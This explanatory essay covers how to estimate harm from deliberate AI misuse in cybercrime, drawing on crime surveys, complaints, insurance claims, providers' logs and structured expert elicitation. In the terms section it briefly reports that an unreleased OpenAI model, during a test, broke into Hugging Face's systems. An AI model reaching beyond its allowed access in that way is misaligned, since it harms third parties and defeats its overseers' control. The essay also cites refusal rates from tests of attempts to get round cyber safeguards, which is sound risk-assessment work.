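# Grounding Estimates of AI Misuse Harm in Incident Data and Telemetry

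## AI misuse harm estimates and the role of expert judgment

An estimate of AI misuse harm is a figure, with a stated uncertainty, for the damage people will do by deliberately using AI systems against others. AI developers need such figures to decide whether a model requires stronger safeguards, regulators need them to write and enforce rules, and insurers need them to set premiums. So far all three have relied mostly on expert opinion. The alternative is to start from recorded evidence, such as crime surveys, insurance claims and AI companies' logs, and to use expert opinion where records are lacking.

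OpenAI relied on internal evaluations and expert assessments when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Critical is the higher of the two danger levels in the company's safety policy. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws. On a newer set of 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a computer once the browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with extra protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

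All of this is evidence about what Astra can do, but the announcements do not estimate how much crime it would add. Such an estimate matters even though OpenAI has already strengthened the safeguards, because safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, limited access to its most advanced cyber functions, and warned that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. Whether the safeguards are about right, much too strict, or much too lax depends on how much harm they prevent.

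### Terms and the basic relation

Misuse here means a person or group deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. It excludes accidents and an AI system's own misbehaviour. Earlier that summer, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The event was serious, but it does not count as misuse because no one had set out to attack Hugging Face.

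Likelihood can mean either how often a harmful event happens in a stated period or the probability that it happens at least once. If events arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ). At a rate of 0.1, the probability is about 9.5%, so the two numbers nearly agree. At rates of 5 and 50, the probability is above 99% in both cases, even though the higher rate means ten times as many events on average. Severity is the harm per event, in money, people affected or another stated unit. Multiplying the yearly rate by the average severity gives the expected harm per year.

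A rate also needs exposure, which is the population and period that the count covers. Forty claims in a year is a rate of 4% if there are 1,000 insurance policies, but 0.04% if there are 100,000. The counts come from incident data, which are records of events that happened to victims, and from telemetry, which is what a system records about its own operation, such as usage logs, alerts from automated classifiers and account bans.

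Baseline harm is the harm that would occur without the AI capability under assessment. Uplift is the increase over that baseline which AI causes, whether through more attackers, more attempts, more successes or more damage per success. With uplift as a proportion, the basic relation is:

added harm = baseline harm × proportional uplift

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, apply this to cybercrime. On their baseline of roughly $500 billion a year, an uplift of 20% would add $100 billion, 2% would add $10 billion, and 0.2% would add $1 billion. The difficult part is choosing which figures to multiply.

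The baseline and the uplift have to cover the same crimes. If AI raises losses from one kind of fraud by 30%, and that fraud makes up a tenth of all cybercrime losses, total losses rise by 3%. Applying the 30% to the total would overstate the added harm tenfold. The uplift should also be a net figure, because AI helps defenders as well as attackers. Lukosiute and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI's overall effect on cybercrime is beneficial.

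Estimates of how much harm a model adds also depend on the comparison date. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy behind the Astra decision, OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. If a developer instead compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, ten successive models that each added 2% would never look alarming, though together they would raise harm by about 22%.

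The relation fails altogether when the baseline is zero. Any percentage increase on zero is still zero, so a harm with no precedent needs a direct estimate of its probability and severity.

### Harm thresholds in company policy and law

A harm threshold is a stated level of damage at which a company policy or a law requires a response. The best-known thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred or more and measure different things.

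OpenAI counts harm as "severe" when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Lukosiute and colleagues take $100 billion as the point where some company thresholds begin. Read literally, "hundreds of billions" begins at $200 billion, which would require a 40% uplift on their baseline.

A rise in ordinary cybercrime, however large, may not count under OpenAI's policy. For a capability to join the categories that OpenAI tracks most closely, its harm must be "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Millions of small frauds spread over a year do not fit that description well. Yet OpenAI lists automation that scales up existing attacks among the dangers of its lower cyber level, "High", and such automation is how the rise would come about. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical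 capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the policy. Most of the current version dates from December 2023, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, sets a much lower figure. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses or damage of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, so a wave of fraud that took $50 billion from victims a few thousand dollars at a time would not qualify. The WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017, which did not involve AI, cost up to $10 billion on the high-end estimate that Lukosiute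 and colleagues cite, ten times the law's dollar figure.

For cyberattacks, the law's definition also requires that the model act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, this excludes a gang that directs a model step by step through an extortion campaign, however much it steals. The law's cyber clause therefore covers only part of what researchers in this field call misuse.

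California is adding to these rules. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the governor told state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations. In November, the governor's office published its next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

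The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, gives no dollar figure. It lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" among the systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that this wording could cover the scaling of many smaller attacks as well as one catastrophic event. If they are right, developers must also address the cumulative harm that California's definition leaves out, though each developer must decide for itself how much of that harm is acceptable.

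None of these texts specifies an acceptable likelihood of harm. SB 53 and OpenAI's policy both specify a severity, but on likelihood SB 53 contains only the word "foreseeable" and OpenAI's policy only the phrase "sufficiently minimize". A developer could therefore estimate the probability of a billion-dollar incident perfectly and still not know whether it was too high. By contrast, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US aviation regulator's rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

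In practice, developers mostly test capability instead of estimating harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has tabulated its members' cyber thresholds, and nearly all of them describe things a model can do. Google's comes closest to quantifying harm, referring to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no number. Meta's list is unusual in naming economic damage from fraud and scams at scale. The Forum defends capability thresholds on the grounds that developers can test capability before release, whereas risk thresholds measure the right thing but are hard to apply reliably. It also concedes that terms such as "significant" and "meaningful" uplift leave developers to judge how much uplift is too much.

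OpenAI goes further in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document for SB 53 and the European code. It states that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence, using sources that include external data, post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents. But its three cyber tiers again describe capability, and the final decision on whether a model has reached a tier is a "holistic judgment".

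### Why experts filled the gap

Analysts who know that a model can write exploits have had little except expert judgment for estimating how many billions in losses it would add. Murray and colleagues split cyber risk into steps in their models and ask specialists to estimate the unknown ones. They say they use experts because data on realised harm from AI is scarce, and they note that the nuclear power industry has long done the same. The data is scarce partly because AI involvement is hard to recognise. A company that loses money to a fake invoice can tell the police how much it lost, but it seldom knows whether a language model wrote the email.

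The other reason is that release decisions are made quickly. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. An annual crime survey could not have informed the decision in that time, and there could have been no record of crimes committed with Astra before its release.

The weaknesses of expert opinion are well known from other fields. By unaided judgment I mean—

opinion that a specialist gives without a structured procedure or a set of data to check it against. Psychologists have found for decades that people who offer a range and call themselves 90% sure of it miss the true value far more often than one time in ten. Experts on AI are no exception. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, on the account of its chief scientist that Constantin reports, the company had underestimated what the model could do. These were the people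 who knew the model best, and the error was one of false reassurance. Overconfidence does not always mean alarm.

Asking more experts helps less than it seems to, because they rely on the same sources. Published estimates of global cybercrime run from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, and Lukosiute and colleagues warn that security vendors may inflate theirs for publicity. Ten specialists who all start from the same vendor's figure will agree with one another, and their agreement will look like confirmation. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, a standard formula shows that their average is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 2.

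The lack of feedback is probably the most damaging fault, since it keeps experts from correcting the others. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained. Murray and colleagues observe that a forecast that a model will "significantly" increase cybercrime is much harder to prove false than one with a number in it. They hope that numbers will fix this, because if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show none, reviewers can go back and find the mistake. That check works for a tenfold rise but not for a 20% rise, which would already add $100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues consider cybercrime data too incomplete to reveal increases of that size directly. Safeguards also make forecasts harder to check, because if a developer restricts a model and no wave of attacks follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the restriction may have worked.

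Despite these faults, there is a strong case for using expert judgment, because records always describe older models under older safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also much better at finding and exploiting flaws. Abuse records from the predecessor would therefore understate what a successful attacker could do with Astra and overstate how easily an attacker could get its help. Only someone who understands both changes can judge which matters more. The refusal rate on a test set is not enough to decide this, because a determined criminal can keep trying.

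Developers also cannot rely on incident records to anticipate a kind of attack that has never happened. OpenAI notes in its policy that past deployments are an important source on existing risks, but that new ones may call for safeguards against harms that nobody has yet suffered. A developer that waited for incident data before guarding against an engineered pandemic would not act until one had occurred.

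The objection is to unchecked expert judgment. Records can often establish the baseline, and sometimes the frequency and cost of particular crimes, so experts need to judge only what a new model changes. Asking them to estimate the total in one step fails to use what is already known.

### The main kinds of record

Victimisation surveys ask a sample of people or businesses about crimes against them, including those they never reported. Complaint systems, such as the one the FBI runs for internet crime, collect only what victims choose to report. Breach investigations reconstruct how intruders entered a particular organisation and what they did there. Statistics on vulnerability exploitation show which software flaws attackers have used and how soon after disclosure. Insurance claims record the cost of incidents and, unusually, come with a known number of policies, so analysts can calculate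 rates. Abuse reports from AI providers describe accounts caught misusing their models. These reports offer the most direct evidence of how criminals use AI, but seldom show what the victims lost.

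## Breaking an estimate into quantities that data can inform

Nobody has ever counted danger, so no survey or claims file can answer the question "how dangerous is this model?" People have, however, counted criminal gangs, ransom payments and the cost of rebuilding a company's network. To use those records, an analyst has to divide the question until at least some of the parts are things that somebody has counted. For misuse, the usual division has four factors:

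expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

The first three multiply to give the number of successful attacks a year, and the fourth is severity. AI can raise any of the four, and modest increases compound because the quantities multiply. A 20% rise in all four would slightly more than double the harm.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, built its December 2025 methodology on this product. In it, Murray and colleagues set out six steps: choose scenarios, build them, set a baseline, pick indicators of AI capability, estimate uplift from those indicators, and combine everything by simulation. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the steps to nine kinds of cyberattack.

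### Choosing and building scenarios

Each scenario in this method combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. Actors range from hobbyists to the best state hacking units. There were 560 possible combinations, far too many to model, so the team kept nine that were common in the past, realistic, distinct from one another and likely to be affected by AI. These include invoice fraud by an amateur, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of electricity networks, and theft of weapons designs by a state.

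To choose the types of attack, the team started from recorded behaviour. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind had drawn on more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and its security subsidiary, Mandiant. They used these cases to pick representative attack types, such as phishing, malware and denial of service. They then divided each attack into stages, asked experts which stages consumed at least 10% of the attacker's resources, and measured how far AI reduced the resources those stages required.

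This is a good use of incident data that is too limited to support a damage estimate. A log of attempts shows what criminals want AI for, but not how often they succeed or what the victims lose. This log covers only the attempts that Google's analysts could see, so it probably under-represents criminals who run open models on their own machines.

Murray and colleagues could not use the list as it stood because it included types such as phishing, which is only one step of an attack. They worked with security experts to turn the types into complete attacks. Their selection still favours kinds of attack that have happened before. The experts suggested newer possibilities, such as AI worms attacking self-driving cars, but Murray and colleagues judged that these would make up little of the risk over the next 12 months.

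To build each scenario, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 objectives, such as gaining entry or stealing data. They included an objective only if failing at it would end the attack. Their rule was not to divide a step further if data existed on its outcome but not on the ways of reaching it.

### A baseline for ransomware against small companies

The baseline describes attackers who get no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues publish one baseline in full, for a gang of about ten people who rent ransomware from a larger criminal operator. The gang breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees through an unpatched flaw, copies the data, encrypts it and demands payment.

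The count of gangs starts from LockBit, an operator that had 193 affiliates (the groups that rent its software) at its height. From this, the paper assumes 700 affiliates across the leading operators, of which about 200 were ten-person gangs. According to industry statistics, 40% attack companies of this size, 40% both steal and encrypt data, and 29% enter through a software flaw. Applying these percentages leaves about nine gangs, rounded to 10, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. The wide range is justified because other sources cited in the paper find data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, and doubling the 40% figure would double the estimate.

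They estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts per year. A calculation based on working hours gave 150, one based on past successes gave 350, and one based on how often a gang needs a payout to stay motivated gave 400. They weighted the working-hours figure most heavily.

For the probability of success, they multiplied nine steps, each conditional on the one before:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 6.4%

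The 0.60 is the chance of getting in, and the 0.50 is the chance of then running malicious code without being stopped. Few public records help estimate these numbers, since attackers do not publish their failures. The 0.50 is inferred from how many companies have detection software and how few have staff to answer its alerts. Because the estimate multiplies nine figures, small errors in the same direction compound. If all nine were a tenth too low, the result would be about 60% too low.

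Harm per successful attack is easier to estimate because victims know what they paid. About 30% of victims pay, and the estimated average payment is $550,000, which comes to $165,000 when averaged over all successful attacks. Recovery adds $650,000, based on a survey by the security company Sophos. That figure is probably high, because Sophos asked companies about their most significant attack.

The baseline is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The paper checks this by scaling the implied ransom income up to the 3,000 or so people it estimates work as affiliates. The result is $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million in ransom payments that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported for 2024. The match is encouraging, but the check covers only the ransom, which is a fifth of the modelled harm, and it assumes that all affiliates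 earn about the same.

The model fits less well in another comparison. It implies about 13 successful attacks per gang per year, while LockBit's affiliates hit more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three per affiliate per year. The model uses "affiliate" to mean a whole gang in its count of actors but one person in its estimate of attempts, and the second meaning gives a gang of ten 30 to 40 successes a year. Court records offer some support for treating an affiliate as one person, since two convicted affiliates had each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years. The choice changes the baseline, before any effect of AI is included, more than tenfold, from about $24 million with three successes per gang to about $280 million with 35.

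Finding a problem like that requires a published model, which is perhaps the best argument for publishing one. Murray and colleagues also had a security expert review each baseline, and they tested one of these reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. They conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk.

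That is too strong a conclusion from one person and three numbers. A reviewer who caught false figures only half the time would still catch three out of three in one test in eight, and by the usual 95% standard the result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. It also matters how far off the false figures were, and how many of the nine genuine ones he would have challenged. A planted error is also not much like a real one. Real errors often come from public statistics that the reviewer has read too, so he may find them reasonable. Showing experts a finished model may also pull their own estimates towards it, a related weakness that the companion report acknowledges.

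### From test scores to uplift

To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues needed evidence about AI systems that they could link to each factor. They considered reports of real incidents involving AI but left them out because there were too few for a robust quantitative analysis, and because reports about existing models may be a poor guide to new ones. The uplift estimate therefore uses no AI incident data, although ordinary incident data shaped the baseline.

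Incident data should become less scarce as reports accumulate. The problem of older models will remain, but that is a reason to give incidents less weight, hardly a reason to ignore them. The team seems to agree, and has since said it is working on adding incident trackers, tests on simulated networks, and analysis of transcripts of AI systems at work. Incident counts could then also be used to update the experts' estimates statistically.

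For the first version, the team used two benchmarks, which are cheap to rerun on each new model. They were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each factor, the team picked a few tasks of increasing difficulty. It asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI could reliably solve, and to estimate the factor's value for a gang with unrestricted access to that AI. The answers form a curve that relates test scores to the factor's value, such as the probability of getting into a network.

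Some of these links are weak. No benchmark measured extortion, so the paper ties the ransom factors to Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of the quality of the encryption. The paper acknowledges that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either test. The curve also ends at the hardest task, so a model that solves everything, as OpenAI's Astra did on ExploitBench, gets the highest value on the curve however far its abilities extend beyond the test.

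### The IDEA protocol

The team collected the estimates using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's reasoning and answer again. For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their percentage confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Letting experts choose their own bounds and then rate their confidence in them is supposed to reduce overconfidence. The group then discusses the answers, everyone makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the results.

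Murray and colleagues invited 43 security experts, and nine took part. Forecasters with strong track records ran the discussion. The small-company ransomware model alone needed 50 estimates from each expert. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

Some problems remained under the protocol. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Experts who know they are far from the group's view should probably give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities.

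Nine such exercises would have been too expensive, so for the other eight scenarios the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five security specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which both panels estimated, the simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average, but gave quantities up to 70% lower.

### Combining the estimates by simulation

To show the uncertainty that multiplying best guesses would hide, a probability distribution was fitted to each expert's answers for each factor. A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. It repeated this 100,000 times, and the results form a distribution of yearly harm. Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert preserves the pattern that someone pessimistic about one factor is often pessimistic about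 the others.

With the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely figure for small-company ransomware was $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. For an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

The $103 million can't be compared directly with the $102 million baseline to measure how much AI added, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. In a lopsided distribution, the average lies well above the peak. If the number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anything from 1 to 40, the formula Murray and colleagues use gives an average of 13.5, and the gap grows when several lopsided factors are multiplied together. They therefore measure uplift by comparing averages. By that measure, the human experts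 expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did, in places by more than a factor of ten.

AI at the late-2025 level raised the average harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs, and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The study attributes these decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. It also attributes them partly to an artefact of the ranges those experts gave, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's and so lower the average even if the best guess stays the same. The study advises against using its exact figures for decisions, and this evidence supports that advice.

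The simulation also covers less than its wide ranges suggest. The ranges express uncertainty about the average attack, so they probably understate losses that come mainly from a few extreme events. The models hold defences constant and assume that attackers can use the AI without restriction, although the paper notes that an extra factor could represent the chance of getting past a developer's safeguards.

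### Many small questions or one large one

Why not simply show the experts the new model and ask them how much damage it will do in a year?

One critic of the nine models has argued for roughly that, on the grounds that the largest uncertainties lie in how the factors affect one another, and a fixed product leaves those effects out. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and attackers will run out of easy targets. An expert who answers the large question can account for all of this. The critic also distrusts agreement on small questions. If experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they actually disagree with the structure that the organisers chose, and the calculation hides this.

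The SaferAI team replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about, and pointed to older research in which dividing a question improved the estimates. It conceded that those studies might not apply here, and that recombining the parts could erase the gains. Its stronger point was that experts who answer one large question may each be imagining a different attack, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or interpret the question differently. A single total also cannot show which step AI helps most, which defenders need to know. The team would like to use both approaches and check the detailed model against the direct answers, but has lacked the time and money.

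The critic seems right about prediction. None of the nine models lets the number of attackers change with profit, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model this link. But records can correct very little in a direct estimate. If an expert's estimate of $300 million turns out to be too low, nobody learns whether there were more gangs or larger ransoms than expected.

The sensible compromise is to break an estimate down only as far as the records allow, then make the parts agree with those records. In the ransomware case, successful attacks per gang are easier to observe than either attempts or the success rate. There was a reason to separate the two, since AI might affect them differently, but their product could still have been required to match the recorded number of successes. Experts could then estimate the overall quantity directly, as a check on whatever the product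 leaves out.

How far the records go differs by factor, and a source that is excellent for one can be useless for another:

| Quantity | Source that can inform it | Source that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Seized or leaked membership records of criminal groups; for users of AI, accounts banned by providers, with duplicates removed | Victim surveys, because one gang can have thousands of victims |
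| Attempts per actor | Seized attack logs, or blocked attacks that defenders can trace to a known group | Complaints to the police, because few people report a failed attempt |
| Probability of success | Breach investigations combined with counts of similar attacks that failed | Breach investigations alone, because each begins with a success |
| Harm per success | Insurance claims and victim surveys | AI providers' abuse reports, because providers seldom see the losses |
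| AI's effect on any of these | Trials that compare people working with and without AI; incidents with reliable attribution to AI | Benchmark scores alone, because they do not show what attackers do with the capability |

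## Estimating existing harm: the example of cybercrime

The ransomware baseline of about $102 million a year covers only one kind of gang attacking one size of company. To judge whether a model adds much to crime as a whole, a developer needs a similar baseline for all cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues, writing for the research nonprofit GovAI, collected 27 estimates. Seven came directly from the original publishers, and the team roughly calculated the other 20 from surveys, complaint totals, cryptocurrency flows and similar data.

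Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year: $200 billion that individuals lose, $200 billion that attacks cost businesses and public bodies, and $100 billion that organisations spend on defence. The 90% interval, $100 billion to $1 trillion, expresses their own uncertainty and is not the output of a simulation. Most of the arithmetic takes only a line or two, so anyone can redo it and see how much depends on a few judgment calls.

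### What counts as damage

If a gang encrypts a hospital's files and the hospital pays a ransom, the ransom is a direct cost, meaning money that passes from the victim to a criminal. Response costs are what the hospital then pays consultants, lawyers and equipment suppliers to get running again. Defence costs are what organisations spend to prevent attacks, whether or not anyone attacks them. Indirect costs are the further losses that attacks cause, such as cancelled operations, deaths, lost revenue, stolen designs and customers who no longer trust the service.

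Lukosiute and colleagues count the first three and exclude indirect costs, because estimates of those rely more on subjective judgment. They also exclude the distress of fraud victims, the suffering of people whom gangs traffic into scam compounds, and damage to national security. They think the omitted harms may well exceed the direct costs they count.

The cost categories overlap slightly. Their definitions count time when staff cannot work as an indirect cost, but the British survey figure they use for businesses includes that time, and they call it a response cost when discussing the survey.

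Their definition of cybercrime is also broad, covering both attacks on computers and fraud committed using computers. Fraud made up 85% of the losses that Americans reported in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Lukosiute and colleagues include it because police already see criminals using AI for fraud, and because much fraud relies on data stolen in earlier breaches. That seems right for a general baseline. But if a model's main new ability is breaking into networks, the model would affect a good part of the $500 billion in harm only indirectly.

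### Scaling up complaints

The quickest route to a global figure starts from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2024, it received nearly 860,000 complaints with total losses of $16.6 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply that by 10, on the assumption that one victim in ten complains, and by 3.8, the ratio of world GDP to US GDP:

$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 ≈ $631 billion

The figure of 10 comes from the head of the centre, who said that complaints represented 10% to 12% of US victims in 2016. Nobody seems to know how he arrived at that estimate, though British estimates are similar, at 14% for fraud and roughly 10% to 18% for businesses. If 90% of victims complained, the same calculation would give $70 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues consider 90% extreme and use it only to calculate the low end of the plausible range.

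A subtler problem is that the calculation multiplies dollars by 10, a factor that refers to victims. This works only if victims who don't report lose as much on average as those who do. But someone who has lost $200,000 is surely more likely to report it than someone who has lost $50. If the 10% who report account for 30% of the money lost, the right multiplier is 3.3 and the global figure falls to $210 billion.

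The complaints also leave out most of what an attack costs a company. The FBI recorded 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of $32 million, or about $9,000 each, while the baseline by Murray and colleagues put the average harm of a successful attack on a small company at about $800,000. The FBI says its ransomware figure normally omits lost business, wages, equipment and outside help, and that some victims report no loss. Complaints can also overstate losses, because investigators sometimes freeze or recover stolen money after the victim has reported it lost.

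Losses reported to the FBI rose to $20.877 billion in 2025, which raises the estimate by $163 billion to $793 billion if the multipliers stay the same. The Consumer Federation of America uses a smaller multiplier, about 7.1 times the FBI's total. It put US losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion, as reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), which would come to $563 billion worldwide. The federation's figure and the FBI's both grew by 25.8% in a year, as one would expect if the federation multiplies the FBI's total by a constant, so its figure is not an independent check on the complaints.

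### Why surveys are better than complaints

In a victimisation survey, researchers question a random sample of known size, so they obtain a rate as well as a count. The technical report for the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) lists random sampling and the inclusion of very small firms among the survey's strengths, since both reduce selection bias.

The next edition, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), shows that a complaints centre would miss most incidents. Only 40% of businesses that had noticed a breach or attack told anyone outside the organisation about the worst one. They most often told a bank, and fewer than 4% of affected businesses told Action Fraud, the national reporting centre. Among those that told nobody, 72% said the incident was not significant enough to report.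 This supports the suspicion that unreported incidents cost less than reported ones, and that multiplying reported losses by 10 overestimates the total.

Companies can only report attacks they have detected, so surveys miss a spy who copies files for five years without being discovered. Surveys are also poor at measuring rare, enormous losses, and this weakness matters a great deal for the business estimate.

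### Businesses and public bodies

For businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues use the 2025 British survey, which covered 2,180 firms. In the previous 12 months, 43% had noticed a breach or attack. Of those, 16% had suffered a negative outcome, such as stolen money or lost files, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Spread over all businesses, including those with no loss, that is:

0.43 × 0.16 × £8,260 ≈ £568, or about $727 per business

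Four more multipliers take this to the world:

$727 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion

The 3 converts the cost of the worst incident into the cost of all incidents in the year. The 1.4 million is the number of UK businesses with employees, the 1.8 adds the public sector, and the 32 is the ratio of world GDP to UK GDP. With the slightly different roundings printed in the GovAI report, the result ranges from $164 billion to $180 billion. The final estimate is rounded to $200 billion, with about $125 billion of that attributed to response costs.

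DSIT advises against extrapolating its cost figures because the margins of error are likely to be very wide. Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge this but extrapolate anyway, because they want only the order of magnitude. That is a fair reason, but it limits how anyone can use the estimate later.

The multiplier of 3 has the weakest support. Businesses that noticed any attack reported roughly 20 a year on average. If only the worst incident cost anything, the multiplier would be 1 and the total $59 billion. If all 20 cost as much as the worst, the total would be about $1.2 trillion. The true value is surely much closer to the low end, since most attacks are phishing emails that achieve nothing, but 3 is a guess, and the paper calls it a subjective judgment.

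The 1.8 multiplier is probably too high. It is based on government spending being about 44% of UK GDP, since 1 / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 1.8. But government spending includes pensions and benefits, which are transfers of money and involve few computers to attack. If the state's share of actual economic activity were 25%, the multiplier would be 1.33 and the total would be $130 billion.

In the newer survey, 43% of businesses again noticed a breach or attack, and 19% of those had a negative outcome. With the old average cost, these figures would raise the estimate from $176 billion to $209 billion. The average cost cannot be updated because DSIT has stopped publishing it. The department no longer considers the mean robust, since a few victims can dominate it, and a figure that comes mostly from one or two firms might also reveal who they are.

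DSIT now gives the median and several other points on the distribution. Among businesses with a negative outcome, the median cost was £560, a quarter lost £3,000 or more, a tenth lost £10,000 or more, and one in twenty lost £15,000 or more. Replacing £8,260 with £560 in the formula would be a mistake, because a total is the number of victims times the mean, and the median does not reflect how much the worst-hit victims lost.

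The published points set a lower bound on the estimate but no upper bound. If every business lost only the minimum for its place in the distribution, the mean would be about £1,900 and the global total, with the other multipliers unchanged, would be about $47 billion. For the mean to be £8,260 on the new distribution, the costliest 5% would have to lose an average of more than £100,000 each. DSIT had cost figures from 169 businesses with a negative outcome, so that 5% is eight or nine firms before weighting. Between 60% and 90% of the business estimate would then depend on what those firms told an interviewer.

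Lukosiute and colleagues suspect that the survey misses the largest losses. Fewer than 80 of the businesses that gave cost figures had 250 or more employees, and some British companies have over 100,000. Other government research, mentioned in Computer Weekly (2026), puts the average cost of an incident at £195,000, nearly 24 times the survey's mean. That research presumably covers more serious incidents. Using its average in the same formula would give more than $4 trillion, so the cost and frequency figures must use the same definition of an "incident".

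### Individuals

The estimate for individuals starts from a survey that Breen, Herley and Redmiles conducted in summer 2020. They asked about 10,000 American adults, in plain language, about six kinds of crime: goods that never arrived, buyers who never paid, extortion, overpayment scams, advance-fee fraud, and card or bank fraud. Multiplying the prevalence of each crime by its mean loss and adding the results gives $49 per adult per year. Lukosiute and colleagues preferred this survey to an Australian one, which based its average loss on only 40 respondents, and to a Dutch one, which did not ask about money.

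They then adjust for inflation (1.25), the number of US adults (267 million) and the size of the world economy (3.8):

$49 × 1.25 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $62 billion

This covers only the six crimes. To include the rest, they divide by the share of cybercrime against individuals that the six represent, but their report gives inconsistent values for that share. The table of inputs lists 14%, the formula beneath it uses 30%, and the stated result of $240 billion would require 26%. The text doesn't resolve the discrepancy, since one passage describes the 2024 share as similar to 30% and another describes a fall from 30% in 2019 to 14% in 2024.

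The following table shows how each choice affects the estimate. It keeps $200 billion for businesses and $100 billion for defence, and adds a share calculated from the losses reported in the FBI's 2025 complaints.

| Share of cybercrime that the six crimes cover | Losses of individuals | Total | Increase in the total that adds $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (printed formula) | $207 billion | $507 billion | 20% |
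| 26% (reproduces the stated result) | $239 billion | $539 billion | 19% |
| 14% (table of inputs) | $444 billion | $744 billion | 13% |
| 5.4% (by money lost, 2025) | $1,159 billion | $1,459 billion | 7% |

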